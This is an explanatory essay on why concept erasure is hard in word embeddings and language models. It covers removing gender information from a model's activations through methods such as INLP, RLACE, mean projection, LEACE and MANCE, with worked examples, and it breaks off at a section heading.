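# Why it is hard to find and switch off a concept such as gender inside a large network

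## What it means to switch off a concept in a network

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for changing a neural network so that it no longer carries, or no longer uses, a particular piece of information, called a concept, such as the gender of the person a text is about. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Gender fits this definition only roughly, because it covers what a word means ("sister"), what a pronoun signals and what a stereotype suggests ("nurse"), and people disagree about what it should cover. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) defines the concept as the gender a model expresses, infers and uses to classify someone, based on both pronouns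 and stereotypes, and assumes for simplicity that a single axis can represent it.

One reason to switch off a concept is fairness. A language model that ranks job applications may infer gender from the rest of a CV even after the employer deletes the name. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, raise the same worry about search systems that find CVs for a vacancy. The other reason is to test what a model relies on. If removing the information about gender changes the ranking and damages nothing else, the ranking depended on gender.

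### From tokens to activations

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this as repeated addition. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. The running total for each token is the residual stream:

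h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the two halves of each layer. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

The attention half of a layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head takes information from one token's residual stream and adds it to another's. In "The nurse said she was tired", heads can carry information about the nurse to later words. The other half, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, handles each token on its own. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size.

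Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer subtracts it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information this way. Information about gender may therefore enter with the embedding of "she", move to other tokens through an attention head, and reappear in altered form in a later MLP's output. Anyone who wants to remove it has to choose at which layers and tokens to do so.

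### Directions and superposition

Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated ones, especially in language models. Researchers therefore look for a concept such as gender as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each property of the input has its own direction in that space and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. The classic evidence is that the word vector for "king", minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen". Such a direction need not line up with one coordinate of the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

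A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more properties than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and their colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were active most of the time, the two most important each got a direction and the other three got none. When each was absent 90% of the time, all five got directions, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The drawback is interference, which means that when one property is active, the others look slightly active too.

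The paper warns that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that theories that assume weak superposition may not describe the regime in which large models operate. If so, the gender direction in a language model overlaps with many other directions.

### Reading a concept and projecting it away

To find out whether activations contain a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations alone. The probe must beat the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A linear probe also gives the direction along which it separates the classes.

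Call that direction u, scaled to length 1. The basic removal step subtracts from an activation x the part that lies along u:

x' = x − (x·u)u

Suppose a network has three-dimensional activations and its gender direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with positive values on the feminine side. If the activation for "nurse" is (2, 1, 5), its coordinate along u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Removing the component along u subtracts (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5). If the activation for "carpenter" is (−1, −3, 1), its coordinate is −3, and the same step leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1). Both words now have a coordinate of zero along u, so a probe that uses only that coordinate cannot distinguish them.

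They still differ in the third number, 5 against 1. Suppose this number tracks hospital work. If the jobs with high values are mostly ones that are associated with women in the training text, a new probe can still predict gender from this number quite well, even though the projection did what the formula specifies.

Under superposition, projecting out one concept's direction also weakens other concepts whose directions overlap with it. In the pentagon, this would shorten the two neighbouring directions by about 5% and the two on the far side by about 41%. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller, but there are many more of them.

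Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to test what a model relies on. They worked with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and with grammatical properties instead of gender. They trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until a new probe's accuracy came within one point of always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), which uses other removal methods in the hope of removing the information more cleanly, divides the test into four questions: does the model contain the information, does it do worse without it, does it do worse than after losing the same amount of random information, and does its performance recover when the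 information is put back?

Removing information about detailed part-of-speech labels from BERT lowered its word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.5%. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing that information barely changed word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2%, so BERT apparently did not need it. When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's own training, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did. Even so, a high probe score is a poor measure of how much a model depends on the information.

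### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who reports having switched off gender in a model could mean any of these:

- Gender is unreadable. A newly trained probe does no better on the activations than the majority rate.
- Gender is unused. The model's outputs no longer depend on it.
- The edit is specific. Everything else that the model knows and does is as it was.
- The edit is durable. It holds on inputs unlike those used to design it, and it survives further training.

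A concept can be switched off by one measure and not by another. BERT's phrase boundaries were easy to read from its activations, but the model barely used them. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a similar mismatch for gender. They measured how compactly a probe can encode the gender labels of biographies when given the model's activations; a higher "compression" score means that gender is easier to read. One of the debiasing methods they tried was to train BERT-base further with a higher rate of dropout, the random disabling of units during training. The model improved slightly on all three of their benchmarks for bias in its outputs, but compression in the last layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63. The changes are small, but someone judging by the outputs alone would have concluded that gender had become harder to read, when it had become easier.

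A concept removed at one layer can return at a later one. Suppose that a projection at layer 10 makes gender unreadable in the activation for "nurse". An attention head at layer 11 can copy the information back from the neighbouring tokens, whose residual streams the projection didn't change. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that any direction found in this way may steer the model's behaviour and still be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

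Switching off a concept such as gender is hard because the rest of the network's information has to stay intact. Setting every activation to zero would make gender both unreadable and unused, but it would erase everything else too. Elazar and colleagues came close to this when they removed the grammatical relations between words from BERT. The removal took 738 of the model's 768 dimensions and reduced word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%. Deleting 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, which suggests that the damage came mostly from the number of directions removed.

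A concept that has been switched off may not stay off, because later training can unintentionally change where the network represents it. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained their models further to predict occupations from biographies, gender became much harder to read from the activations, in many cases harder than in a network that had started from random weights. They suspect that most of the remaining bias is in the classifier added on top. I see no reason to expect further training to make a concept harder to read in general.

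### The first case: word embeddings

The split between these claims appeared in the first well-known attempt to remove gender, which used an older kind of word embedding that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence around it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used a public set of 300-dimensional vectors learned from Google News text, and these vectors do produce the analogy in the title. Bolukbasi and colleagues worried about uses such as web search, where a search engine built on these vectors could rank John's student page above Mary's for a query about computer science, even if the pages were identical except for the names.

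They began with ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some words have other uses ("to man the station"), but one direction accounted for most of their variation, and they used it as the gender direction. They subtracted the projection onto this direction from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, as in the formula above, and rescaled the result to length 1. Words with gender in their definition kept their gender component. They listed 218 such words from dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million words in the vocabulary.

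A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" ended up equally far from both. Because "male" and "female" both lay on the feminine side of zero, this step had to centre each pair first. Later "affine" edits deal with the same difficulty by moving a coordinate to a chosen neutral value instead of to zero.

The method worked in their own tests. They had the embedding generate 150 analogies to "she is to he" and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. A majority of workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the edit and in 6% after it. The embedding had completed "he is to doctor as she is to…" with "nurse", and now completed it with "physician". Scores on three standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points. This was decent evidence that one use of gender had declined and little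 else had changed.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, were the first to train a new probe on the edited vectors. They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. For another test, they took the 500 most feminine and 500 most masculine words by the old measure, excluding words gendered by definition, and used a standard algorithm to sort their edited vectors into two clusters without labels. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had been on the masculine side and checked whether this still tracked the word's original bias. They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, a 2018 method that trains vectors from scratch so that most gender information collects in one coordinate, which the user can then drop.

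| Test | Projection, before → after | GN-GloVe, ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender of unseen words | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original bias | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| The same, professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

With two equal classes, guessing would score 50% on the classifier test. As in the three-number example, the explanation is that removing one direction of 300 leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which moved with it. Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated this problem, which they called indirect bias. They showed that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football" largely because of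 gender. After the edit, such words ranked lower on the list, but the researchers had no ground truth for measuring the improvement.

I think the later numbers are solid evidence that gender could still be read from the word vectors, but somewhat weaker evidence of prejudice. The most feminine words in the test included "breastfeeding", "mums" and "bra", and a vector for "breastfeeding" would represent the word poorly if it held no information about who does it. Gonen and Goldberg also did not build the CV classifier that they warn about.

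A follow-up, *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021), repeated the clustering and classification on more embeddings. One of them, RAN-GloVe, had done well on several tests of gender bias, including one on working out whom a pronoun refers to, but a classifier could still recover the gender labels from its vectors with high accuracy. The paper suggests that many practical applications may not need complete suppression, or that there may not yet be a test that catches the indirect effect. For a fixed system with a known task, it seems reasonable to me to accept incomplete suppression. But Gonen and Goldberg were worried about a classifier that someone trains later on the same vectors, which can pick up any gender information still readable in them.

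## Why different methods find different gender directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues picked their gender direction by hand, from ten pairs of words. Later methods learn the direction from labelled examples, and their designers use a test introduced by Gonen and Goldberg, in which a new probe trained on the edited vectors should fail to predict gender. The methods often find different directions. On the same BERT activations, deleting one method's gender direction leaves a linear probe 99% accurate, while deleting another's reduces its accuracy to chance.

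### Learning the direction from a classifier

An obvious way to find a gender direction is to train a linear classifier and take its weight vector, w. The classifier predicts "female" or "male" from the sign of w·x + b, so its prediction depends only on the activation x's coordinate along w. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) built a removal method on this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the same repeated projection that Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing. Each round trains a new linear classifier on what is left of the activations and projects out its weight vector, which removes one dimension for a two-class concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the 7,500 most feminine and 7,500 most masculine words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly before the edit, but its accuracy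 fell to 54.4% after 10 rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs, such as "she" and "he", only lowered it to 80.7%. The researchers concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions, many of them too subtle for people to think of.

Two years later, a group with the same first author reached the opposite conclusion. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, trained the projection itself. Their method, RLACE, is a game between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P that may delete only k directions:

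min over θ, max over P:  Σₙ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here yₙ is the gender label of example n. The algorithm alternates between adjusting θ to predict gender better from the projected activations and adjusting P to make the prediction worse. INLP deletes the direction of a fully trained classifier, regardless of how well a new classifier could predict gender afterwards. RLACE keeps training the classifier as P changes, so removing a direction is of little use if the classifier can easily predict gender without it.

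They compared the methods on BERT's activations for short online biographies, each labelled with a gender and a profession:

| Removed from the activations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| 1 direction, INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100 directions, INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| 1 direction, RLACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| (Always guessing the most common label) | 53.5% | 30.0% |

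Removing the one direction that RLACE found was enough to reduce gender prediction to guessing. INLP had to remove about a hundred directions, which lowered accuracy on professions by seven points. On GloVe, removing one RLACE direction was again enough, while gender could still be predicted better than by guessing after INLP had removed 20. The number of rounds that INLP needs is therefore a poor measure of how many directions a concept occupies.

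For linear regression, Ravfogel, Twiton and their colleagues proved that INLP is not optimal. If X holds one activation per row and y holds the labels, the best direction for predicting y is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but the best direction to remove is Xᵀy. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ corrects for how much the activations vary in each direction, which helps prediction but usually turns the vector away from the direction that needs removing. With two equally common classes and activations centred on zero, Xᵀy points from the mean of one class to the mean of the other.

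### A worked example

In a simple example, activations have only two coordinates, and the average "female" activation minus the average "male" one is (2, 1). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently and follow bell curves with variances of 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations of 2 and 0.5). The first coordinate has the larger gap between the classes, but its spread is so wide that they overlap heavily. The second has a smaller gap but much less spread, so it separates the classes better.

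The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its gap divided by its variance, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4. The weight vector therefore points almost entirely along the second coordinate. Along this vector, the class means are √(2²/4 + 1²/0.25) = √5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations apart. If the classes are equally common, a boundary halfway between the means classifies about 87% of cases correctly.

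Projecting out (0.5, 4) leaves only the perpendicular line, along (8, −1). The class means are still 1.86 apart on this line, with a standard deviation of 1.99, so a new classifier is right about 68% of the time. What remains is mostly the noisy coordinate, because the projection deleted most of the precise one. A second round of INLP would bring accuracy to 50%, but only by deleting the only remaining dimension.

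Projecting out the mean gap (2, 1) leaves the line along (1, −2). The gap's component on this line is proportional to 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. One projection therefore makes the class means coincide, and no classifier can do better than 50%. The cosine between the two directions is 0.55, so they are about 56 degrees apart.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed removing the mean gap and called the method mean projection. They attribute the many rounds INLP needs to the classifier it commonly uses, a support vector machine, which places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the classes. Only the outermost points of each class determine that boundary, so the many points further inside may still lie on separate sides after the projection. The two-coordinate example shows that this failure can happen even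 without outlying points, because the classifier there is the best possible one and its direction is still the wrong one to remove.

On the GloVe vectors, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, a level that INLP reached after 14 rounds. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, while INLP changed 43.

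Most of the improvement that seemed to come from INLP's extra rounds came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. With INLP, the agreement between the vectors and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead applied one mean projection followed by 34 random ones, agreement rose to 0.478 on average. Amnesic probing with INLP has the same problem, because removing dimensions can have effects unrelated to the concept being removed.

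### The same disagreement in GPT-2

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, saw this difference in the behaviour of a 48-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when he edited its activations between layers 23 and 24. A linear classifier could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy. After he moved every activation to the median value along the classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90%, and GPT-2's output barely changed. He then did the same with RLACE's direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first. Accuracy dropped to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" would have been more appropriate.

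Roger first reported that the classifier had found the direction along which the activations differed most, and that RLACE had found the one with the cleanest separation. That would have been strange, because it implied that GPT-2 made little use of the largest differences in its activations. He later discovered that he had swapped his plot titles, and that the classifier's direction was the one with the clean separation, while RLACE's had the large differences. He credits Haghighatkhah and colleagues with the explanation.

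The two-coordinate example also makes the effect on behaviour plausible. If a later layer uses only the first coordinate, where the classes differ by 2, projecting out the classifier's weights reduces this difference to 1.85, so the layer receives nearly the same information as before. Projecting out the mean gap instead reduces the difference to zero.

This experiment was small, with a few sampled continuations per prompt. It also removed only one classifier direction, whereas INLP is designed to remove many. Roger found the same pattern for left-wing and right-wing politics, and for gender in a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M. But removing RLACE's direction from GPT-Neo damaged the model's abilities on every subject, so a large effect on behaviour does not prove that a method has isolated gender.

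Shauli Ravfogel, first author of the papers on both methods, replied that the result had surprised his group too. RLACE had begun as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. INLP turned out to be optimal for minimizing explained variance or correlation, but not in the classification case.

The difference also appears with concepts designed to be independent. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, an undated project page, describes tests on CLIP, an image model, using synthetic pictures in which shape, layout and stroke vary separately. Removing one INLP direction lowered the accuracy of probes, but classifiers on top of CLIP still sorted the pictures well. RLACE lowered the accuracy of both, but it needed careful tuning because the default 75,000 training steps often worked worse than 10,000.

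### LEACE and the theorem about class means

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a concept is linearly erased if and only if every class has the same mean activation. They call such a concept linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Convex losses include cross-entropy, the usual choice for training probes.

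If all classes have the same mean, the concept is guarded against linear predictors trained with a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss on its average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction at the class mean. When all classes share one mean, the predictor can therefore do no better than a constant guess equal to its output at that mean.

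Conversely, suppose the class means differ. Starting from the best constant guess, a small change to the weights in the direction of the difference between the means lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear predictor.

Mean projection satisfies this condition for two classes, and so do many other edits. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

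r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all activations. The matrix W "whitens" the data by rescaling and rotating the activations until they have the same variance in every direction. P then picks out the directions that covary with the gender label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from x.

With two classes, mean gap g and an invertible covariance matrix Σ for all the activations together, this simplifies to:

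r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·g)] g,  with w = Σ⁻¹g

The vector w points in the same direction as a least-squares classifier's weights. LEACE thus uses both competing directions. It uses w to measure how far an activation lies towards one gender, and g to move it back. In the worked example, w is proportional to (1, 8), and μ can be set to zero. For the activation (3, 1), the fraction is (3 + 8)/(2 + 8) = 1.1, so LEACE subtracts 1.1 × (2, 1) and returns (0.8, −0.1).

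LEACE and the first round of INLP both move every activation onto the line along (8, −1). INLP moves activations by the shortest path, which leaves the class means at different points on the line. LEACE moves them parallel to the gap between the class means, so both means land on the same point. LEACE's average squared change is 2.25, compared with 4.5 for mean projection.

On BERT's activations for the biographies, LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance and ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE. Belrose and colleagues also measured the gap between how often a profession classifier correctly recognised men's and women's professions. The edit lowered the classifier's overall accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

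Different methods may find different gender directions partly because gender can be undetectable across all biographies together but still detectable among those of nurses, a limit that Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020.

The theorem covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%, while for men it is −1 for 90% and 9 for the other 10%. Both means are zero, so logistic regression would give the coordinate no weight, yet guessing gender from its sign is right 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main eraser, gives a similar warning about a measure of how well a score ranks pairs of examples.

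Haghighatkhah and colleagues had also noticed that a few outliers can pull the mean away from most of a class. Their alternative uses a kind of multidimensional median, which takes a great deal of computation in high dimensions. Separately, giving the classes equal means does not limit what a nonlinear probe can detect.

### Features that merely go along with gender

All of these methods depend on labels, and labels cannot separate gender from whatever accompanies it in the sample. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this can make removal harmful. They prove it for a case that should favour the probe, where some coordinates contain only gender, others contain only the information for the main task, such as profession, and the gender coordinates alone separate the gender labels perfectly.

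Even then, profession may correlate with gender among the activations closest to the boundary. A classifier that maximises its margin can widen it by putting some weight on profession. This doesn't improve its accuracy, but it tilts its direction towards profession.

Suppose the first coordinate encodes profession, the second encodes gender, and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Two people in the same profession have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3). Projecting out the probe's direction turns these into (−0.8, 0.6) and (2.08, −1.56). A classifier that uses the sign of the first coordinate to predict profession gave both people the same profession before the edit, but now gives them different ones because of their gender. Further rounds of INLP keep shrinking the activations and can eventually destroy all the information needed for the task.

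Kumar and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied INLP without retraining them. A good removal method should not affect such a classifier. In one task, the classifier predicted whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept to remove was the author's gender. They varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no relation) to 99%.

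Whenever the concept and task labels were correlated, accuracy on the tweet task eventually fell below 60%. On a task about whether two sentences contradict each other, with negation words as the concept, accuracy fell to chance. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, task accuracy began to drop after some rounds of INLP. At that round, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP was applied.

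They argue similarly against adversarially training the network itself, because the main classifier may still use the concept even when a probe performs at chance. RLACE instead leaves the network unchanged and trains only a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues had themselves found that adversarial training of BERT did not work, since new probes could still predict gender with over 99% accuracy.

In his reply to Roger, Ravfogel accepted that INLP and RLACE rely on correlation and that one can construct cases where INLP finds a subspace far from the true one. He added that his group had acknowledged this before. He said the methods are effective in practice and that experimenters can test how robust the subspace is. He did not think the critique explained why INLP needs so many rounds, since it needs them even on its own training data. Belrose and colleagues accept that INLP does needless damage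 and present LEACE as the remedy.

LEACE reduces the damage, but it doesn't answer the objection about correlated features. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a sample are nurses, and profession and gender are each coded as +1 or −1, the mean gap between women and men is (1.2, 2). It would be (0, 2) if nursing were equally common in both groups. By the theorem, a linear eraser has to remove the whole gap, including the part that comes from profession. What it erases therefore depends on how the training examples were sampled as well as on the formula.

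Some of the experiments already allowed for this. When they worked with biographies, Ravfogel, Elazar and their colleagues trained the classifier in each round of INLP on people from a single profession, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues calculated a separate mean gap for every profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a newer erasure method, SPLINCE, as keeping the concept linearly guarded while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label, though the user still has to specify which task to protect. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups SPLINCE with LEACE as a covariance-based method, in contrast to INLP and RLACE, which work by making a predictor fail.

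### Readable information that a model does not use

In amnesic probing, researchers infer that a model must have used a property if it does worse without it. The correlated-features problem weakens this inference, because removing the property may also remove information correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the model the correct labels for the removed property and retraining its last step. Removing broad word classes such as noun and verb lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, and the labels raised it to 97.3%. For grammatical relations, the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, so the removal must have taken out other information as well. The extra training makes these recovered scores hard to compare exactly with the original ones.

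Belrose and colleagues repeated the word-class experiment, editing one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict word class more accurately than by always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP affected word prediction most at layer 6, whereas the effect of LEACE was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. Someone with only the INLP results would probably have placed BERT's reliance on word classes in the wrong part of the network.

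It is safer to infer that a model does not use a property because removing it does no damage than to infer that it does because removal does damage. Elazar and colleagues found that phrase boundaries were easy to read from BERT, but removing them did not hurt word prediction. Accidentally removing correlated features would normally add to the damage, so it can hardly explain why there was none. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the layer they edited. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal across the properties they studied, but there were only six.

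This inference holds only if the removal worked. After Roger removed the classifier's direction, a new probe could still predict gender with 90% accuracy, so the nearly unchanged text is no evidence that GPT-2 doesn't use gender.

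## What can still be read after linear erasure

LEACE gives women and men the same mean activation, but gender may still be perfectly readable. Suppose women's activations lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE would leave these activations unchanged.

The product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a nonlinear probe that learns to multiply them is always right. Even a linear classifier does better than guessing if it answers "woman" whenever the coordinates add up to more than 1. It is then wrong only about (−1, −1), which makes it 75% accurate.

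The 75% accuracy is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers convex losses such as cross-entropy but not accuracy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct answer. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693 per example. If the 75% rule applies the logistic function to x₁ + x₂ − 1 to get its probabilities, the three points it classifies correctly have a loss of 0.313 each. The fourth has a score of −3, which is confidently wrong and gives a loss of 3.049. The average is 0.997, which is worse than guessing. A less confident version of the rule has a loss closer to 0.693, but never below it. A linear probe trained in the usual way therefore learns to guess 50% every time and scores 50% accuracy, although a line with 75% accuracy exists.

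### What a later classifier can give away

An employer might erase gender from stored CV vectors and then train a new classifier on them. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, asked whether the decisions of such a classifier can reveal the erased gender. They call activations X log-linearly guarded against a concept Z if

H(Z) − H(Z | X) < ε

Here H(Z) is the lowest cross-entropy a constant guess can reach, H(Z | X) is the lowest a log-linear model (logistic regression or its multiclass version) can reach from the activations, and ε is a small tolerance.

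For decisions with two outcomes, such as "invite" or "reject", they proved that the decisions reveal no more than the activations do. The proof assumes that a model can output only two probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Such a model can't do better by giving less confident probabilities, so the condition depends only on accuracy. Equal means aren't enough to meet this condition. The four points have equal means, but a line classifies 75% of them correctly. An employer whose classifier happened to invite only applicants with x₁ + x₂ > 1 would invite only women.

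When a classifier has more than two classes, log-linear guardedness does not ensure that its predictions hide gender. Ravfogel and colleagues use an arrangement like the four points, with one cluster in each quadrant. A four-class classifier with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) assigns each quadrant to a different class, and since each quadrant contains only one gender, the predicted class reveals it. The four scores are linear in the activation and have the same average for women as for men, but picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, and it makes gender readable. The papers on INLP and amnesic probing had implied that a linear last layer could not recover an erased concept, but a language model's last layer also ends in a choice among many tokens. The theorem shows only that a classifier that reveals gender exists when each region contains a single gender, and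 training on professions need not produce one.

### Erasing what a nonlinear probe finds

Besides the means, an eraser can match the covariances, which describe how the coordinates vary together. In the four-point example, the coordinates have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, so the covariances differ along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Removing only (1, 1) moves both female points to (0, 0) and leaves the male points in place, so distance from the origin now reveals gender. Removing both directions works, but in two dimensions nothing is left. In a model with thousands of dimensions, losing two more costs little. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, take this step after LEACE, as preparation for a nonlinear method that works in rounds:

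1. Train a small nonlinear network to predict gender from the current activations. Retrain it from scratch every eight rounds, because each edit may expose information that the old probe did not use.
2. For each activation, compute the gradient of the probe's prediction, which is the direction in which a small move would change the prediction fastest.
3. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited activations, and the directions in which these neighbours vary most. Keep only the part of the gradient along those directions, giving more weight to the ones with more variation, and scale the result to length 1. Call it û.
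4. Replace the activation x with x − λ(x·û)û, where λ is as large as possible without moving x by more than a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

With λ = 1, the last step would be the ordinary projection. In the text experiments λ averaged about 29, which means many steps move the activation past zero.

The third step rests on the hypothesis that natural activations occupy a thin, curved region of the space, so moving within that region should damage other information less than moving out of it. Avitan and colleagues tested this with a version that follows the whole gradient. It left 6 to 10 points of leakage on average and often did more damage than allowed. But this version also used one fixed λ for every activation, so the limit in the fourth step may explain some of the difference.

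They ran the method on 13 open language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on three concepts: gender in the short biographies, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the safety of an answer. In each of the 39 settings, they used activations from a middle layer. Leakage is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the majority rate. They measured damage as the accuracy a probe lost on a control concept, which for gender was profession.

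After LEACE, leakage averaged 18 to 19 points. A nonlinear probe could still predict gender with 74.3% accuracy on average, against a majority rate of 53.9%, and with 88.9% accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B. Matching the covariances as well lowered the average only to 68.7%. The same step was nearly enough to stop the probe from predicting sycophancy, so gender apparently takes a more complicated form. In Mistral-7B, accuracy for sycophancy fell from 92.0% after LEACE to the majority rate of 55.1% after the covariance step.

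The full method, MANCE++, consists of LEACE, the covariance step and then the rounds above:

| Allowed damage | Settings within the limit | Average leakage in these | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33 of 39 | 1.6 points | 19 |
| 3 points | 37 of 39 | 0.0 points | 32 |
| 5 points | 38 of 39 | 0.0 points | 34 |
| 10 points | 39 of 39 | 0.0 points | 35 |

These averages probably make the edits look somewhat better than they are, because Avitan and colleagues evaluated the edit on the test set after every round and reported the one with the least leakage within the limit. LEACE produces only one edit, so its results didn't involve this selection.

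Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to erase. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in only 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by at most 1 point, but in 12 when it could fall by up to 5. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best edit within the 1-point limit left 21.5 points of leakage, while a 3-point limit allowed an edit that left 0.8.

### Why removing gender damages profession

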